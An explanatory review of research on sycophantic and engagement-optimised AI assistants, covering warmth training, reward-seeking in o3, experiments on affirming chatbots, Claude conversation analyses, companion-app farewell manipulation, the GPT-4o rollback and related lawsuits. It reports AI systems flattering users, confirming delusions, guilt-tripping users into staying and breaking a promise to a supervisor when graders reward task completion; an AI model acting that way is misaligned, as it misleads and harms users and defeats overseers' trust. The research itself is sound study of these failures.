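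*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer effort to make AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. Meta trained 15 successive versions and released eight to the public between July 2024 and April 2025. In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight increased engagement over the version they were compared with. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth.

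Meta's main reward came from trained annotators who compared replies by how engaging they were. The team found data on users' own behavior too noisy to serve as the main reward. It predicted whether someone would continue the conversation or leave a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select training examples. It left open how to use such signals as a direct reward, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o in 2025.

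These tests show that a company can repeatedly raise engagement among real users, but not that it did so by flattering them. The characters' success rate at following instructions also rose, from 59.2% to 84.8%, so people may have talked to the characters more because they played their parts better.

### Training for warmth

If approval mainly rewards a positive tone, it matters whether a warmer tone affects what a model says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this without using approval as a reward. They had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites.

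The warm models' error rates rose on all four tests: by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average effect was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

The warm models made more errors than the original models, and the gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. The gap was 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, compared with 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

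Any extra training can damage a model, so to separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals' and were consistently lower than the warm models'. This is the most important control, although warm and cold replies may differ in ways other than warmth.

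Other checks support the same conclusion. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length still left an average effect of 6.99 points. They did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, sometimes lowered accuracy too, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

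Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate warmth with inaccuracy from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who rewarded warmth over accuracy in earlier training. If the second explanation is right, approval would have contributed indirectly even in this experiment, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. A developer might avoid the problem by training on replies that disagree kindly.

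### Pleasing the grader instead of the user

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the simulated user also graded the model's outputs. In most training, the user and the grader are separate, so the grader may reward something the user doesn't want. A model that has learned to aim for high scores from the grader will please users only where it predicts that doing so will score well.

The two motives are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same answer. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated them by changing what models believed. They used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

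Researchers made two copies of a version of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that graders reward a compact way of building lists in Python and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. If each copy's code follows the preference attributed to graders, then graders influence the model more than users do. The documents had to describe both preferences because a model trained only on the grader's preference may treat it as the user's too. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have recognized that it was being tested.

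Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. When the documents pitted two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less between earlier and later versions, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

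A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style, and made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then could not finish its task without breaking the promise. The late version of the model broke it 87% of the time when the documents said graders rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said graders rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

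The late version had already broken the promise about as often before it read any documents. The big change came when it learned that graders wanted honesty. It then kept its word, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership cared more about finishing the task. A developer could conclude from the 9% that the model had become honest, when its honesty depended on what it believed about the scoring.

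The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also had trouble detecting a preference for pleasing users. When the researchers deliberately trained a different model to please users, it still slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training, but it makes the comparison with users less certain than the trend over the o3 run.

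For personal advice, the distinction affects what a developer gains by no longer rewarding users' approval. Suppose a rubric rewards an assistant for considering the brother's side of the quarrel. A model that has learned to give whatever answer is rewarded would challenge the woman as long as it expected to be scored by the rubric. If it came to expect that her thumbs-up would decide its score, it might tell her she had been right all along.

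## Experiments on people who use agreeable assistants

An assistant that tells a user she was right may please her without helping her. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to an agreeable assistant or a more critical or reserved one, then comparing how they judge their own behavior, how they feel and whether they want to use the assistant again. Many of these experiments take only a few minutes, but some have followed people for weeks.

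### How often assistants take the user's side

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions such as faking a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged against the poster in all 2,000 cases. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average, and they affirmed 47% of the harmful actions.

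The paper's summary says that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The paper's figures show that this is a gap in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as a relative increase. On the advice questions, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models 77 to 94%, with an average of 87%. The average gap is therefore 48 points, which means the models affirmed users more than twice as often. A relative figure can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate is zero. That rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts with an unfavorable verdict, not because every reader agreed with the verdict.

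The percentages for advice also leave out most of the answers. The researchers counted only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, because their annotators couldn't reliably separate implied endorsement from neutrality. According to the tables in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, this removed 69% of the human answers and 79% of GPT-4o's. If every answer counts, GPT-4o explicitly endorsed the user in 19% of cases and humans did so in 12%, a much smaller gap. They differed more in how often they explicitly rejected the user's action. Humans did so in 19% of answers, GPT-4o in 2%, and no model in more than about 7%. All 11 models rarely told users they were wrong, and some, including GPT-5, also endorsed users far more often than humans did.

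Most of the models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were from the same generation as GPT-4o. GPT-5 was the main exception, and it scored almost the same as GPT-4o on the advice questions. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for current assistants.

### Three experiments on personal conflicts

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, registering their analysis plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. In one case, a man tells his parents that his wife is pregnant while they are all staying with his brother, whose wife miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants read a reply that either defended or criticized the man. In the third experiment, discussed earlier, people spent eight turns talking with a version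 of GPT-4o about a real conflict.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with replies in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got the affirming reply with people who got the critical one. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. In the live-chat experiment, the average feeling of being in the right was about 5.2 in the affirming group and 4.2 in the critical group. Average willingness to apologize, make amends or change was about 4.4 in the affirming group and 4.9 in the critical group. On average, people in the affirming group were still slightly more willing than unwilling to repair the relationship.

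Participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the first and third, they also trusted the affirming model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

The first two experiments also tested possible remedies. A machine-like style did not weaken the effect on people's judgments, so an assistant that only sounds less friendly would probably do as much harm. Labeling a reply as AI-written didn't help either. People trusted it less than the same reply labeled as human-written, but it influenced them just as much. People who thought the adviser was objective were affected more strongly, and in the live chat about as many people spontaneously called the affirming model fair or unbiased (7%) as the critical one (8%).

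### What the experiments compared

The measured effects depend heavily on what affirmation is compared with. In the live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. Neither version was instructed to give a balanced answer. The experiment had no neutral group because the researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the 25% difference may therefore come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it.

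The version instructed to affirm users was realistic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users at close to the same rate.

It is also unclear whether people in the live chat should have been more willing to apologize, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party, and nobody heard the other side. For the imagined disputes, Reddit users had judged who was in the wrong, but their norms may differ from other people's. The researchers got similar results for the models' behavior when they used paid crowdworkers' judgments instead.

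The closest evidence on whether participants would apologize comes from letters they wrote to the other person in the dispute, since nobody checked whether they later apologized to anyone. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. This difference is large, but in the imagined disputes the recipients were fictional, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong.

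A defender of happiness as the objective could add that the experiments didn't measure happiness. People who felt vindicated may have left in a better mood, even if a friend or sibling never got an apology.

### A dispute over the human baseline

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts the causal result but questions the comparison with humans. As quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people behave in ordinary social life, where they flatter each other too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

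In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same assistant for advice, editing and a neutral outside opinion. They chose judgments from people with no stake in the dispute as their baseline because users often expect AI to be neutral in that way. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than strangers do.

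Meng's objection weakens the claim that assistants are unusually sycophantic, since a sister or best friend might take the woman's side just as readily. It doesn't affect the three experiments, which compared replies with each other rather than with a human baseline. If friends flatter as much as chatbots do, their flattery may be harmful too. In the second experiment, an affirming reply had about the same effect whether people thought a human or an AI had written it.

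### Political opinions

Researchers can run a similar test with political arguments by measuring people's opinions before and after a conversation. Steve Rathje and colleagues did this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, people discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their views, questioned them or had no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

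After short conversations with a validating chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. Talking to one that questioned their views had the opposite effect. The validating chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Yet people preferred it and chose to talk to it. They considered it unbiased and the questioning chatbot highly biased, so a developer who asked users to rate fairness instead of enjoyment could still reward validation.

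The third experiment tested the effects of a sycophantic chatbot's one-sided facts and its validation separately. Some versions gave facts supporting one side, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason people's opinions became more extreme and more certain, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the chatbot. This fits the finding of Cheng and colleagues that a warm style changed people's judgments less than the verdict did. It also suggests that an assistant could remain pleasant while giving both sides of an issue, though it doesn't show whether people would keep choosing that assistant.

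Some people hold correct opinions too weakly, so becoming more certain is not always a mistake. The stronger evidence of harm is that people's opinions moved in whichever direction the researchers had told the chatbot to push, and that people didn't recognize the bias when it favored their own views.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking assistant

A single conversation can't show whether people tire of an agreeable assistant or come to depend on it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot tried to form a relationship. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses simulated emotions, talks about experiences it supposedly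 had and shows interest in the user's life. This behavior overlaps with sycophancy, but a chatbot can act like a friend and still disagree with the user.

The researchers used the language model Llama 3.1. As Yang and colleagues did with agreement, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with relationship-seeking. They added or subtracted this pattern in different amounts to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal to intensely personal. Because the adjustment was continuous, they could treat it like the dose of a drug.

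After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher than the colder ones on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, partly because people had come to like the colder versions more. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any time. A developer who trained a chatbot on reactions to first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a personal style later on. Waiting a month to collect ratings would reduce this error, but the relationship-seeking versions would still be rated higher.

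Engagement and attachment both peaked at a moderate dose, somewhat above the typical level that the researchers measured in models released in 2025. A developer who optimized for engagement would therefore tend to avoid the most extreme behavior, but would end up near the level that produces the most attachment.

### Wanting without liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because a person can crave an experience they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot, and wanting mainly by how sad they felt when conversations ended. With the relationship-seeking versions, engagement fell over the month while sadness at parting rose. People also felt less understood over time, which is hard to explain if they were simply forming a deeper friendship.

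Participants who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also more interested in AI companionship afterwards, by about 6 points out of 100. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later. At the end of the study, 44% of the daily users said goodbye to the chatbot when given the option.

The researchers sorted people by how their own ratings changed over time. For 45%, liking and wanting rose together, but 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The chatbots' relationship-seeking behavior accounted for only a small part of this group. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, one extra person developed the pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. If the conversations were also about emotional topics instead of politics, the estimate was one in 11.

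This is decent evidence that how much people want something can differ from how much they enjoy it, but not of addiction. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and some of it may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending. Participants also followed a set schedule of conversations, so the study measured how much they said they would want to return, not how often they would have returned unprompted.

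### Effects on wellbeing

Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimate was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. The estimate for loneliness and social connection was slightly positive but also compatible with zero. People felt 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a colder one, but this advantage shrank over the month.

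People who discussed their feelings and personal lives with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had used the chatbot only once, the politics group was better off and the personal group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations take up time that people could spend on something more beneficial. The comparison with the single-conversation group is weaker than the others, because the researchers didn't assign people to the two studies at random.

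Personal advice could still help if people act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

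These figures make the results on personal conflicts more worrying, because they suggest that people often act on what an assistant tells them. But they don't show that people would follow sycophantic advice as readily, and they rely on participants' own reports of following advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

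Following the advice didn't make people happier than talking about hobbies did. Discussing a problem lowered wellbeing for a while, perhaps because it brought the problem to mind, but by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed. The one positive result was that people whose chatbot had their personal details reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up than people whose chatbot didn't. Kirk and colleagues found no such benefit from giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations.

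Neither study compared the chatbot with no conversation, so talking to any chatbot might have helped both groups equally. Luettgau and colleagues cite other research in which conversations with AI briefly improved people's moods. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. Supportive chatbots can therefore make people feel better in the short run, but the longer trials provide little evidence that making a chatbot act more like a friend adds a lasting benefit.

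### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those who could discuss whatever they liked.

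People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it longer, and the correlation doesn't show that chatbots cause loneliness. It is a problem for an objective based on engagement either way, because the heaviest users are on average doing worst.

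### Companion apps that don't want to say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and many depend on keeping people in conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas and two colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The chatbot responded to about four in ten with an emotional appeal to stay. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, others hinted at a secret or photo the user would miss, and some described the character physically holding the user back. One app designed for wellness used none of these appeals.

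The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who received a manipulative reply engaged up to 14 times as much as those who received a neutral one. People stayed because they were curious about what the chatbot had hinted at, or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain the increase. Using extra messages as a measure of approval would therefore count angry replies as successes.

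The study doesn't establish whether developers designed these farewells or the models learned them from training data. People who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it to others, especially when the chatbot had sounded needy or controlling. As with clickbait, a system that plans further ahead might therefore avoid these tactics.

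## Usage records and incidents from deployed assistants

In most experiments, researchers choose the assistant and often the topic. Companies' records show what people ask for when nobody has set them a task, and some include the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that developers can use in training. But nobody randomly assigned these users to different kinds of assistant, so the records are weaker evidence about causes than experiments are.

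### Disempowerment potential

Sharma and colleagues analyzed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges with "disempowerment potential," meaning those that could lead someone to believe something false, adopt value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone going through a rough patch in a relationship who asks whether their partner is manipulative. Claude could distort the person's beliefs by agreeing without question, displace their values by telling them to put self-protection ahead of communication, or draft a confrontational message that they send as written and later regret. The researchers measured the potential for these effects because they could rarely tell from a transcript whether the partner was manipulative or what the user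 valued.

AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. One version of Claude filtered out conversations where the question was unlikely to arise, such as most coding help, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set that people had also labeled, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "moderate" rating would pass whether the human had chosen mild, moderate or severe.

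| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. Even at the low overall rate of severe potential to distort beliefs, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

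Claude most often reinforced false beliefs by sycophantically validating what users already suspected, and seldom invented the beliefs itself. In one group of severe cases, users described being watched or followed, and Claude answered with phrases like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. The users treated each reply as proof and added to the story. Conversations that could distort beliefs usually escalated, while those about moral judgments or personal decisions more often stayed at the same level.

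Anthropic emphasizes that Claude wasn't pushing people in a particular direction. Users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and Claude obliged. Manipulation is therefore a poor description of many of these cases, but approval is still no safer as an objective, because training a system on approval rewards it for obliging.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up votes than the baseline. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't just a result of users rating some topics more generously than others.

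The researchers then looked for signs that a conversation had affected the user. Ratings fell below the baseline when users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that weren't theirs, but stayed above it when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

People may well reward an assistant until they discover the harm and then punish it, but the method partly guarantees this result. The researchers identified many regretted actions from remarks such as "I regretted it instantly", and false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". People will probably press thumbs-down after writing the first kind of remark and thumbs-up after writing the second.

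Some users ended relationships, lost money or prepared public announcements because of the false beliefs they now held, and most expressed no regret. A developer relying on their votes would have concluded that the conversations had gone well.

In the December sample, which didn't depend on ratings, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude.

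The votes have several weaknesses. People choose when to vote, probably most often after an unusually good or bad conversation. A vote covers the whole conversation, so it may reflect a useful reply that came before the harmful one. The votes also don't show how the same person would have rated a more challenging answer, and someone in distress might be grateful for any attentive reply. Cheng and colleagues did compare affirming and more challenging replies in their experiments, and people rated the affirming ones somewhat higher, which makes the pattern in Claude's votes easier to believe.

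Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to the models. For instance, as assistants make fewer coding mistakes, fewer people complain about code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. This can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

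The researchers found one more hint that users like such conversations. In months when mental health made up a larger share of the rated conversations, disempowerment potential was also more common among them (correlation 0.92). This is very weak evidence, because any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be correlated. Software development's share had a correlation of −0.92, probably because it was falling while disempowerment potential rose.

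### Selecting answers with a reward model

On a simple reading, the votes show that people like these answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether training a model on human preferences would therefore teach it to give more of them. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 32 answers to each, and another model labeled the answers that supported the distortion.

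They used a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. If the reward model favored disempowering answers, as the votes suggest users do, the proportion of these among the chosen answers should have risen as the sets grew, but it hardly changed.

This weakens the simple reading because it separates users' votes from the reward used in training. A reward model that also learns from judgments about honesty and harm won't necessarily reward whatever raises the thumbs-up rate. But selection didn't make disempowering answers any rarer, so a model that already gave them would probably keep doing so. An unchanged average could also hide an increase on some prompts and a decrease on others, as Shapira and colleagues found when they selected answers to factual questions.

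Some of the labels are also debatable. In one published example, a user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and has a report due at 5 asks Claude to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop and eat immediately. The other gives nearly the same advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The grader labeled the first answer disempowering, and the reward model scored it higher, at 0.838 to −0.139. If those scores follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula, they imply that about 73% of people would prefer the first answer, and it is hard to see how it would harm them. The researchers acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes gave different labels to answers that seemed no different. The test may therefore measure a preference for decisive advice more than a willingness to confirm delusions.

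### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 came closer to rewarding votes directly. The company released the update to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

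OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that Tuesday, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

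A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs-up signal scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. If the thumbs-up signal gets a quarter of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 1.0, or 0.2. If it gets half, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.2. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights.

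OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update trained with and without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It called its explanation an early assessment, and said that the model's memory of users had sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that giving models a profile of the user increased unwarranted agreement, so memory is a plausible contributor. The incident is good evidence that a major developer trained and released a sycophantic model while using votes as a reward, but not that the votes alone were responsible.

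The failure of OpenAI's checks is better documented. Its standard tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and safety, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had told models to avoid it in its published guidelines and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one, using thumbs-up votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like it. But the model had been partly trained on approval, and the test measured approval too, so a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to pass.

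Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when user trials look good.

Another of its plans was to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help with flattery that people enjoy at first and tire of later. It would help less with the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and remained pleased with them. The models of Carroll and colleagues also suggest that a longer horizon can give an AI system an incentive to change what satisfies people.

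### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove the model on February 13, 2026, it explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers wanted more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

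The second removal also caused distress. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep the model and that one woman told the BBC she had wept over the "death" of her AI husband. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would remain available. According to the Free Press Journal, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the August removal. More than 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion.

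These users wanted the ordinary GPT-4o, not the version that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after a few days. Critics considered the ordinary version sycophantic too.

These users' approval is harder to dismiss than a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. Many had used the model for months, could compare it with its replacement, and had probably heard the criticism, so their judgment was closer to considered approval. Some also gave practical reasons, such as the model's help with creative work, and outsiders are in a poor position to tell them they were wrong.

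The protests over losing GPT-4o show that people were attached to it, but distress at losing something is poor evidence that having it was good for you. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder about parting from a relationship-seeking chatbot without any detectable gain in emotional health. To find out whether GPT-4o benefited its users, researchers would have to compare their lives with and without it.

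It is also hard to tell how widespread the attachment was. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by January 2026. If that figure includes people on free accounts, who couldn't select the model, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could. Even so, 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is hundreds of thousands of people. The posts that Lai studied have the opposite bias, because people who didn't miss the model had little reason to write about it.

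### Lawsuits over delusion and suicide

The most serious claims about agreeable assistants come from people who say ChatGPT reinforced their delusions and from families who say it contributed to a suicide. These claims are best treated as medical case reports, which describe what happened to a single patient. A detailed case can reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for, but it has no comparison group.

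In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. By December 1, the number of coordinated cases had reached 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in Focal News, a small local news site. Two of the eight original cases involve minors, and four include claims that OpenAI broke California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

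In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, filed the first suit against OpenAI over a user's suicide. They allege that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and isolated him from the people who loved him (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. In a court filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

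Neither of OpenAI's points settles the question. An assistant can recommend help many times and still do harm in its other messages. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have been in danger anyway, but they could also have made him more susceptible to what the chatbot wrote. A court will have the full transcript, which is far better evidence than either side's summary, but it will still have to judge what would have happened without the chatbot.

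Another set of claims concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. A state suit is over whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit is over whether it contributed to his suicide. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit while the state case went ahead. That ruling was procedural and doesn't address whether either claim is true.

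In October, eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs filed 13 more complaints against OpenAI over two days (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependence, much as states had argued against social media companies. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June.

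One of the private suits concerns Mathias Habib, who died at 15. In a press release, his family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

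The rulings so far have settled which courts will hear the claims and in what order, not whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths or delusions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the San Francisco families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. They have one encouraging precedent, an earlier case against the companion service Character.AI in which a judge allowed most of a family's claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge did not find that the claims were true.

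### What the cases can and can't show about approval

Even if the plaintiffs win, the cases may not show that training on approval was to blame. Confirming a delusion looks like sycophancy, but supplying information about self-harm is a different failure. So is introducing a bleak philosophy that the user never asked about, as the Habib family alleges. An assistant could do either without having learned to please anyone. The April 2025 update also can't explain psychosis that developed over months, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. Internal documents about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o and what the company knew would be better evidence of the cause than a verdict.

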